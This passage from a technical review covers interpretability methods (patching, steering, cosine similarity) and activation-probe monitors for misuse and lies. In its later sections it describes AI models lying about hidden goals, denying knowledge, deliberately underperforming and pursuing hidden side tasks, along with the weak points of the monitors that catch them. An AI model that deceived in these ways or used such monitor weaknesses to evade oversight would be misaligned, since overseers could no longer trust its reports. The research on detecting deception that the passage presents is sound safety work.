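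Patching tests whether an activation carries the difference between two texts, as in Marks and Tegmark's experiment with Toronto and Chicago. Makelov and colleagues give the example of inserting one component's activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that component matters for recalling the location. As a check, patching between two texts with the same answer should leave the answer unchanged.

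Steering shows that a change along v can alter the output, but not that the model normally makes such a change. It is the weakest evidence about ordinary processing, especially when α is much larger than the differences between real texts.

All three tests need a comparison with random directions, with changes of equal size. In 4,096 dimensions, an activation of length 100 typically has a projection of about 1.6 onto a random direction. If its projection onto v is 20, setting the projection to zero removes more than ten times as much along v as along the random direction. A fairer control would add a random vector of length 20. But a random vector may have little effect on anything the model computes, so a vector for another real contrast is a harder test. Marks and Tegmark's vector for likely and unlikely text also changed the model's answers about whether statements were true.

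Researchers should also measure outputs that the feature shouldn't affect, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they removed the subspace for character counts. If every prediction gets worse, the experiment shows only that the intervention damaged the model.

### How a patch can activate a dormant pathway

A patch can change the output in exactly the expected way without changing anything the model normally uses. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, so the output always equals x. Only the third value carries the input to the output. The first also varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is *dormant*, meaning that it would affect the output if it changed, but it is zero for every input.

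Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in values from a run on 5, whose hidden values are (5, 0, 5):

| Direction patched | Hidden values after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First value | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second value | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third value | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Diagonal between the first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The diagonal direction is (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two runs have different projections onto it only because their first values differ. Patching along this direction spreads that difference equally over the first two values, which raises the second from 0 to 2 and adds 4 to the output. The output is the same as when the third value is patched, even though this patch leaves the third value unchanged. No input to this network could produce a second value of 2.

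This effect can occur along many dimensions in feed-forward blocks. In the smallest GPT-2, each block reduces 3,072 inner values to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the inner activation don't affect the block's output. Activations can still vary along these dimensions from text to text.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 completes with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to attend to the other name. The feed-forward block in layer 8 lies between these heads but contributes very little. Makelov and colleagues searched this block's inner activations for the direction that most affected the answer when they patched in its value from a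 sentence with the names in the opposite order.

Before any patch, "Mary" was typically about 33 times as probable as "John". The table gives the average reduction in the logarithm of this ratio. A reduction of 100 percent would remove the preference on average, and a larger one would reverse it.

| What they patched | Reduction in the preference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
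| The whole inner activation of the block | −8% | 0% |
| The fitted direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of that direction that affects the block's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The part with no effect on the block's output | 0% | 0% |
| A direction fitted in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the fitted direction in the block had a large effect, but patching the entire block slightly strengthened the correct answer. The toy network behaves the same way. Patching its first two values together gives (5, 0, 1), which leaves the output at 1 because the second value is zero in both runs. The split in the table is a further check. If the model used the fitted direction, the part of it that affects the block's output should have worked about as well by itself, but most of the effect disappeared.

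Makelov and colleagues raise an objection to their own toy network example. If we rotate the axes of the network's hidden layer, the diagonal becomes the axis that carries the signal, and the other two become a disconnected axis and a dormant one. The arithmetic doesn't make the original axes the correct ones. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the feed-forward block's activations with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model. The argument therefore depends on the earlier evidence about which parts of the model perform the task. The block could also contain two real signals that normally cancel, with the patch changing only one. Makelov and colleagues consider this implausible, because a similar direction probably exists in every feed-forward block between two components that communicate a feature.

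The direction they fitted in the residual stream agreed with what was already known about the heads, and they argue that patches there are less prone to the illusion, so they don't conclude that researchers should give up patching subspaces. They also think dormant pathways could explain why editing a fact in a model sometimes succeeds in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

### Steering along a curve

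A straight path between two ordinary activations can pass through points where the model's activations never lie. On the circle of days, which has radius 1, Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart. The midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.22 from the centre, 0.81 from Tuesday and Wednesday, and 0.97 from Monday and Thursday, so it is not close to any day. The point halfway along the shorter arc from Monday to Thursday is between Tuesday and Wednesday, 0.45 from each.

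In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in Llama-3.2-1B, using lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. They call the model's implicit estimate of the distribution its belief. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations formed a curve. Varying the standard deviation gave a second curve, perpendicular to the first.

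They then tried to move the model's estimate of the mean from 300 to 500. Adding half of the vector from the average activation for 300 to the average for 700 moved the mean but made the distribution much too wide. Moving the activation along a curve fitted to the averages kept the standard deviation close to 100.

Curvature alone doesn't make this failure inevitable. If the change is made just before the unembedding matrix, and we ignore normalisation, each number's score halfway along the straight line is the average of its scores at the two ends. If the scores at the two ends produced exact normal distributions with means of 300 and 700 and the same standard deviation, averaging the scores would produce a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and that same standard deviation. In this case, the widening must therefore come from normalisation or from scores that don't produce exact normal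 distributions.

The model can also produce a wide distribution without steering. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean of the list from 300 to 700 partway through, the mean of the model's distribution adjusted quickly, but the distribution widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. Straight steering might produce a similar uncertain state rather than one that never occurs without steering.

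The experiment also distinguishes where activations lie from how a probe reads them. Linear probes told the nine means apart with 87 percent accuracy at the first layer and 99 percent at the last, but a probe fitted to one pair of neighbouring means worked poorly on distant pairs. Steering along the difference between the probe vectors for 300 and 700 also widened the distribution. Moving gradually through the probe vectors for intermediate means kept the width steady, but only between about 300 and 500. Sarfati and colleagues studied only numbers, for which the correct distribution is known.

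In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to questions about days, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They took activations at the last token after layer 28 of the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, reduced them to their 64 main components, averaged them over questions with the same answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The curve forms a loop for days and months.

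If h₀ and h₁ are the average activations for two answers, u₀ and u₁ are their positions along the curve, and s(u) is the point on the curve at position u, the two ways of steering are:

- straight: (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁
- along the curve: s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

In both cases, t runs from 0 to 1 in 50 steps. Steering along the curve from Monday to Thursday made Tuesday and then Wednesday the most probable answer on the way. Steering in a straight line tended to make the probability jump between non-adjacent days, and sometimes made unrelated words more probable than any day.

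To measure the difference, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve, through the model's average output probabilities for each answer. They then calculated how far the steered outputs were from the nearest point on this curve, using −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ), where p and q are the two sets of probabilities. This is zero when they are identical. It is 0.35 if p is split evenly between two days and q puts everything on one of them. Summed over the 50 steps, the distances were:

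| Task | Along the curve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve reduced the distance by a factor of about 2.8 on average. Even with straight steering, the distance averaged only 0.02 per step for days, compared with 0.27 for ages, so most of the outputs for days were close to ordinary ones.

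The comparison is also biased towards the curve. Straight steering replaced the whole activation at the last token, including everything specific to the question, while steering along the curve changed only the 64 main components. This difference may explain some of the gap, and a straight line within the same 64 components would have been a fairer baseline. The curve also passes through the average activation for every intermediate answer. Steering to Wednesday's average should make the model answer "Wednesday", so the results between the averages are more informative.

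A test in the opposite direction avoids part of this problem. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, starting from a straight line. The search didn't use the fitted curve, although it was limited to 32 of the same 64 components. The paths they found lay closer to the curve than straight lines did, with an R² of 0.77 compared with 0.42 for days, and 0.47 compared with 0.24 for ages.

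They also fitted a surface to activations from random walks on a five-by-five grid of words, like the maps that Park, Lee and colleagues studied. Moving the activations along one axis of the surface shifted the model's predictions to words farther along the grid in that direction, with little shift in the other direction. The model's next-word predictions therefore depend on the activations that form the map, although Lepori and colleagues found that models often fail to use such maps in harder tasks.

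In every task, the experiments steered the answer itself, close to the end of the network, so they show how the model turns a representation of the answer into output, not how it works out the answer. Feucht and colleagues found that the same model answers calendar questions by ordinary addition rather than by moving around the circle of months. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test intermediate quantities, or concepts such as refusal and sycophancy, whose structure is harder to see in the next word.

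### Similar activations, different predictions

A small difference between activations can have a large effect on the output. The activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Suppose the final layer scores two words, A and B, giving A a score of 5 times the second coordinate and B a score of zero. The probability of A is then 0.993 for the first activation and 0.007 for the second. A large difference in the first coordinate would have no effect on these probabilities.

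Scott and colleagues argue that something like this happens with ambiguous words, because the activations for a word's two senses became more similar in late layers while the predictions, read with the logit lens, grew further apart. The median cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) between the senses was:

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
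| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

GPT-2 showed a similar rise and partial fall.

To test whether the late activations still mattered, researchers patched the activation from one sentence into the other and counted how many of the ten most probable next words then matched those of the sentence it came from. In GPT-2, the share was about 34 percent for early layers, 78 percent for middle layers and 97 percent for late ones. A high share is almost guaranteed in late layers, because the activation at a token after the last layer fully determines the prediction there. The middle-layer result is more informative, but patching a whole activation doesn't identify which part of it distinguishes the word's senses.

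The contrast between similar activations and different predictions also has simpler explanations. Scott and colleagues kept only pairs whose predictions differed by more than a set threshold, so the predictions had to differ. Their measure of difference also grows when the model becomes more confident. If two words have scores of 1 and 0 in one context and 0 and 1 in the other, the measure is 0.46. Tripling every score raises it to 2.7 without changing the cosine similarity between the two lists of scores.

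Their control for word order suggests that the late fall in distance isn't specific to ambiguous words. They compared the same word in reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In Llama, the distance was much smaller than for ambiguous words, but it also fell between the middle and late layers, from 0.22 to 0.19. This was a fall of about 15 percent, compared with 12 percent for ambiguous words.

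Some of the sentence pairs are also a problem because they are identical up to and including the ambiguous word, as in "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". These models can't use later words, so the activation at "bank" must be the same in both sentences, and patching it would change nothing. According to the paper, the measurements come from the ambiguous word, but for pairs like this any effect must come from a later position, where the words themselves may differ.

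In another experiment, Scott and colleagues set the activations at one layer to zero. In Llama, this removed only 4 to 14 percent of the distance between the two senses, but 95 to 100 percent of the difference between predictions. They take this as a sign that the representations survived while the predictions collapsed. But the difference would also fall by 100 percent if the damage made the model give the same useless prediction for every text. Checking predictions unrelated to the ambiguous words would help distinguish these explanations.

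Despite these problems, the study gives a good reason not to infer function from cosine similarity alone. Scott and colleagues did not train a probe at each layer, so their results don't show whether the two senses remain linearly decodable in the late layers. If they do, a fall in distance would not mean that the distinction had become harder to decode. Patching along the probe's direction could then test whether the model uses the distinction.

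## Monitoring models through their representations

A monitor can rely on information in a representation that the model doesn't use. In the film-review example, it could identify favourable reviews by the coordinate for length if they tended to be longer than hostile ones. If hostile reviews became the longer ones, it would misclassify most reviews. The main tests of a monitor are therefore how well it works on text unlike its training data and how often it raises a false alarm.

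### From activations to an alarm

Researchers build a monitor in five steps:

1. Choose one or more layers, and the tokens to read.
2. Apply a probe to the activation at each of those tokens.
3. Combine the scores into one score for the whole text.
4. Compare that score with a threshold, usually set so that a fixed share of harmless texts exceeds it.
5. Block whatever exceeds the threshold, or send it for a more careful check.

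The method of combining scores matters most in long texts. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, the probe gives ordinary tokens a score of −1, and the threshold is 0:

| Text | Average score | Highest score | Highest average over 10 tokens in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −1.00 | −1 | −1.0 |
| Harmless, with one stray token at 5 | −0.99 | 5 | −0.4 |
| Harmful passage of 10 tokens at 5 | −0.94 | 5 | 5.0 |

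Averaging the scores misses the harmful passage, and using the highest single score raises a false alarm over the stray token. Only the ten-token window gets all three texts right. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that existing probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. Training on long prompts would have cost over ten times as much, so they designed probes that use the highest single score or the highest-scoring ten-token window. These did better on long prompts without being trained on any.

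These monitors need little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations to produce its output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe that reads all 46 layers of a model with 4,096 dimensions. The probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, whereas a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. This makes it practical for a developer to run a probe on every response.

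Activations can also differ when the text is the same. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compares two models that both deny having a particular hidden goal. Only one has the goal, so only its denial is a lie. Once the researchers removed the models' written reasoning, nobody could have told from the text which model was lying. Developers can often read a model's written reasoning today, but it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer, and future models may need it less.

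### Monitors that developers already run

Google DeepMind and Anthropic describe monitors that detect misuse, which is a different problem from detecting lies. A misuse monitor detects requests for help with, for example, a cyberattack or a chemical weapon, and a person can usually label these by reading the exchange. A lie detector must identify cases where the model believes something other than what it writes, which may not be evident from the text. Success at detecting misuse is therefore weak evidence that lie detection will work.

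Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied probes meant to detect attempts to get help with cyberattacks in users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. False alarms are hard to avoid because people who defend computer systems ask very similar questions. The best probes performed about as well as a language model instructed to classify the prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

A monitor that combined the probe with the language model made fewer errors than either classifier alone, though the error bars are wide. It used the probe's classification when the probe's score was very high or very low, and sent the roughly 8 percent of prompts in between to the language model. The findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind has since deployed in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues caution that their techniques do little against attackers who keep adjusting their prompts until one gets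 through.

Anthropic's system screens for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model writes. If the score exceeds a threshold, a separate classifier scores the exchange too, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05 percent of exchanges for refusal. The 0.05 percent includes any real attempts at misuse, so it isn't a false-alarm rate.

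Cunningham and colleagues also had people attack the system about 198,000 times over an estimated 1,736 hours. The attackers found one serious weakness, and no single method got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. In earlier tests, the probe and a separate classifier had less overlap in their errors than two separate classifiers did, which helps explain why combining the two worked. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did.

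### Probes for lies

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) developed a widely tested lie probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reimplemented it. The training data pair true and false statements with instructions to be honest or deceptive, and cut each statement off before its end. The probe learns to tell which instruction was given, using the representations of the last five remaining tokens at a single layer. It scores each token of a response and averages the scores, and its threshold is set to flag 1 percent of replies to ordinary requests.

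The tests used scenarios that encourage a model to lie. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes one in which the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip against company policy, its boss asks whether it had inside information. Other scenarios involve role-playing and deliberate underperformance. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe detected at least 96 percent of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

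Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold so that 1 percent of the *tokens* in ordinary replies exceeded it, rather than 1 percent of the replies. When they corrected this, detection on the role-playing test fell from 96 to 73.2 percent.

A small example shows how such a mistake can matter. Suppose that 98 ordinary replies have 100 tokens each and score 0 throughout, while two others have five tokens each, one scoring 3 throughout and the other 4. A threshold just above 0 looks strict enough because it flags only about 0.1 percent of the tokens, but it flags both short replies, or 2 percent of all replies. To flag only 1 percent of replies, the threshold must lie between 3 and 4, and the monitor would then miss a lie with an average score of 2.

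Later tests used a wider range of lies. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) includes lies that models were prompted to tell and lies that they learned to tell in training. According to Cooney and colleagues, probes like the one above performed close to chance in many of its settings. But some of the labels may be wrong. In one setting, models give incorrect answers to questions about dangerous topics, supposedly to avoid helping the user. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answers from Llama 3.3 70B, and the checker's judgments differed from 34 percent of the labels for lies and 13 percent of those for honest answers.

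Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute built their own tests of lie detection. In the first, they instructed 31 models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to lie about trivia that each model had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Lie detection tended to work better in more capable models.

They then trained 13 models to hide something. These models write about the hidden knowledge in their reasoning but deny it in their answers. One acts as if it knows that the user is a woman. It uses the feminine form when it translates "I was very pleased" into French, but denies knowing the user's gender if the user asks. Besides the probe above, the researchers tested a "did you lie?" probe, which reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer to that question. A third detector looks for a pattern in the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions,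 without using activations.

The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5. For comparison, the last column gives the AUROC on the trained lies.

| Detector | Instructed lies | Trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
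| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Part of the drop comes from where the threshold was set. The first probe's AUROC was still 0.75, but its balanced accuracy was close to chance. Most answers probably scored on the same side of the threshold, which would happen if training had shifted all the scores in the same direction.

A language model that read the written reasoning did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favours this model because Cooney and colleagues had removed responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief.

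### More varied data and more layers

If a probe fails because its training data were too narrow, more varied data should help. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested this by varying the writing style. With ordinary training data, probes had an AUROC of 0.759 in a model with 4 billion parameters but only 0.485 in one with 27 billion. After training on text in several styles, they reached 0.979 and 0.983 on styles not included in the training data. The larger model evidently separated the two classes, but the probe trained on narrow data relied on the wrong features. The paper notes that the improved probes may still detect which instructions the model received rather than deception itself.

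Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, collected a much larger dataset of 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds. Most end with a question about an earlier answer, such as "Did you answer accurately?" The earlier answer may be true or false, and the model may say "Yes" or "No". The model is lying if it says "Yes" after a false answer or "No" after a true one, so a probe can't identify lies just by detecting that the conversation contains a falsehood or that the model said "Yes".

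The probes read six layers, spread from 30 to 90 percent of the way through the model. To score a response, the researchers add a question and take the difference between the probe's scores for the two possible answers, which cancels any shift common to both.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on AI agents that carried out computing tasks, some of which were also told to pursue a hidden side task. After each action, the monitor added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 in the SHADE-Arena test environment and 0.980 in BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models that read only the agent's actions.

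AUROC can understate how much these differences matter in practice, because it averages over all thresholds, including ones with far too many false alarms for practical use. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent in the largest Qwen model, one type of probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than a language model did.

Two features of the test favoured the probes. The language models weren't given the agent's system prompt or reasoning, whereas the agent's activations depend on everything in its context, including the instruction to pursue the side task. Detecting that instruction could have helped the probes, though it wouldn't have been enough on its own, because steps before the side task began counted as harmless. The researchers also set each threshold using the harmless steps in the test itself, so the false-alarm rate on new tasks could be higher.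 On BashArena, where runs were long, they had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task" to avoid too many false alarms.

The value of variety is less certain than these results suggest. Performance kept improving as the training set grew from about 3,000 to 153,000 transcripts, but every training set contained all 28 kinds, so the experiment didn't test whether more variety helps.

Other studies found little benefit from more varied training data. When Cooney and colleagues trained Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe on more varied examples, its median balanced accuracy on instructed lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained models to say whether they had lied, instead of fitting probes. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other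 kinds, and training on more kinds didn't help. They used about 5,000 examples at a time, which may have been too few, or the method may generalise less well than a probe.

The evidence for using several layers is more consistent. Cunningham and colleagues found that misuse probes did best when they read every layer, and did worse each time the number of layers was reduced. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that probes combining information across layers and tokens had an AUROC of 0.98 on Kimi K3, one of the three largest models they tested. Probes that scored each layer separately and averaged the results had AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.94. In the other large models, the difference was at most 0.05.

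### Lies that the text cannot reveal

Hollinsworth and colleagues also applied their probes to eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. The probes had AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of them, and 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that hide what they know about the user's gender. These results are much better than the earlier ones, but the researchers kept a denial only if a language model that judged the answer agreed with a monitor that read the reasoning, so borderline cases may be harder.

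A simpler method worked just as well as the probe. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities of an admission and a denial. A model that would deny lying every time may still give "No" a slightly higher probability when it has lied. The median AUROC across the eight models was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe. The output probabilities therefore contained evidence of these lies that the written answers didn't show, and finding it didn't require the activations.

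The probes failed, with an AUROC of 0.63, on a model that deliberately gives wrong answers to mathematics questions. When the conversation included an example of this behaviour, the AUROC rose to 0.93. The researchers suggest that without an example, the model may not believe that it has the goal.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained another model to recommend a fictional company, Bird Labs, but only when the system prompt said the user was an enterprise customer. With enterprise users, the probe detected 94 percent of the false denials at a false-alarm rate of 2 percent. When the prompt described a free-tier user, it flagged only 2 percent of the same denials. They suggest that in its free-tier role, the model "believes" that it has no hidden goal.

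### Rare lies and frequent false alarms

Tests often contain about as many lies as honest answers, but lies should be far rarer in ordinary use. As an illustration, suppose that one response in 10,000 is deceptive, and that a monitor detects 95 percent of deceptive responses and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the others. In a million responses, we would have:

| | Deceptive | Honest |
|---|---|---|
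| Responses | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags (0.94 percent) are right. In a test with equal numbers of deceptive and honest responses, 99 percent of the same monitor's flags would be right. For half the flags to be right in ordinary use, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500, with detection still at 95 percent. Measuring a rate that low takes tens of thousands of honest examples.

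False alarms are a bigger problem with agents, because a monitor may score every step. If each harmless step has a 1 percent chance of raising an alarm, and the errors are independent, an agent that takes 100 harmless steps has a 63 percent chance of raising at least one. Errors within a run are probably related, which would lower this figure.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose it confirms 90 percent of the true alarms and wrongly confirms 1 percent of the false ones. About 86 true alarms and 100 false ones remain, so 46 percent are right. This assumes the second check makes its mistakes on different responses than the probe does. If it wrongly confirmed half of the false alarms because both had the same source of error, only 1.7 percent would be right. So it matters that probes and separate classifiers make different errors. Reviewers can also use the model's written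 reasoning, its actions, repeated questioning, or readouts such as those from the Jacobian lens.

The calculation also assumes that the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same in use, but the evidence gives little reason to expect this. Truth probes have missed sycophantic lies, done worse on harder tasks, and reversed during long conversations. Most of the transcripts in Hollinsworth and colleagues' dataset are artificial, and other models wrote nearly all of them. Training can also weaken a monitor. Cundy reports in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* that training a model with a lie detector can make it honest but can also backfire.

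### What counts as a known lie

To measure any of these rates, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, argue that they don't yet have enough of them. They are mainly interested in *strategic deception*, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. It is easy to confuse this with other things:

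| Case | Is the statement false? | Does the speaker believe it is false? | Does the speaker aim to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Yes | No | No |
| Actor's line in a play | Often | Often | No |
| Lie | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Misleading half-truth | No | No | Yes |

A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones may not separate any of the other cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues aim for a probe that detects statements the model believes to be false, but such a probe would also flag the actor and miss the half-truth.

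Smith and colleagues identify three difficulties with labelling:

- **Reflexes.** A stick insect deceives predators without planning anything, while a poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will conclude. A model that has learned to give wrong answers to users called Alice may be more like the insect. To find out, researchers would have to see whether its behaviour changes when the user's beliefs do.
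- **Role-play.** In one honesty test, the model plays a secret agent who has to conceal a security incident from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the incident, but it also wrote "I snap to attention" and other stage directions, as if writing fiction. When the researchers asked who would write prompts like those in the test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.
- **Changed beliefs.** When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, the researchers found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. The prompt may have changed what the model believed about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen was not a lie.

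The obvious workarounds for these difficulties have their own problems. Researchers could label a response as a lie when the model's written reasoning says it is one, but they would then count every lie the model doesn't write about as honest. They could train models to lie, but such models may have learned only a reflex. Cooney and colleagues add that this approach is circular. To prove that a trained model is lying, researchers need some other way to detect the lie, so their tests can include only lies that at least one method can detect.

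Labels are also unreliable in practice. Hopkins and colleagues labeled models' answers under pressure by comparing them with the answers the models had given to neutral questions. When a language model with full information about each case reviewed the labels, about 25 percent changed. EleutherAI, a research group, noted that many of the lies in a lie-detection contest were factual claims that a judge could check without understanding the model's goals. Lies about how to weigh evidence would be harder to check, particularly for a judge weaker than the model.

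### When a direction counts as a belief

Labelling a lie requires knowing what the model believes, and a direction that separates true statements from false ones doesn't necessarily represent a belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a belief is defective if it isn't true. Other representations have different standards of correctness. For example, a representation of what most people say about chakras can be accurate even if what they say is false.

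Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards that a belief-like representation should meet: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Many of the experiments on truth directions bear on one of them:

- **Accuracy** means that the representation is usually right on subjects the model knows about. Most truth directions meet this standard on simple facts.
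- **Coherence** means that related claims fit together. A direction that scores both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true fails this test, as many directions fitted only on affirmative statements do.
- **Uniformity** means that the same representation works across subjects. The transfer between factual, fictional and ethical claims supports it, and the failures on arithmetic and sycophantic lies count against it.
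- **Use** means that the representation guides what the model does. Marks and Tegmark changed a model's verdicts by adding a truth direction, but the general direction found by Ying and colleagues had almost no effect on which facts the model recalled.

No direction described so far has met all four standards across a wide range of subjects and conversations. Detecting intent is even harder. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* argues that researchers first need to work out how descriptions such as "the model is deceiving us" relate to the mechanisms inside a model.

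A monitor can be useful before anyone settles these questions. Cooney and colleagues consider it plausible that lie detectors will contribute to audits alongside other tools, even if they detect something that merely goes along with lying. They also describe a more ambitious hope, that detectors will support claims such as "this model does not believe that it has a hidden goal, with at least 95 percent probability", but consider it well out of reach for the methods they tested. The later probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues are much more accurate, but their results from a free-tier conversation with the Bird Labs model would have supported the wrong claim.
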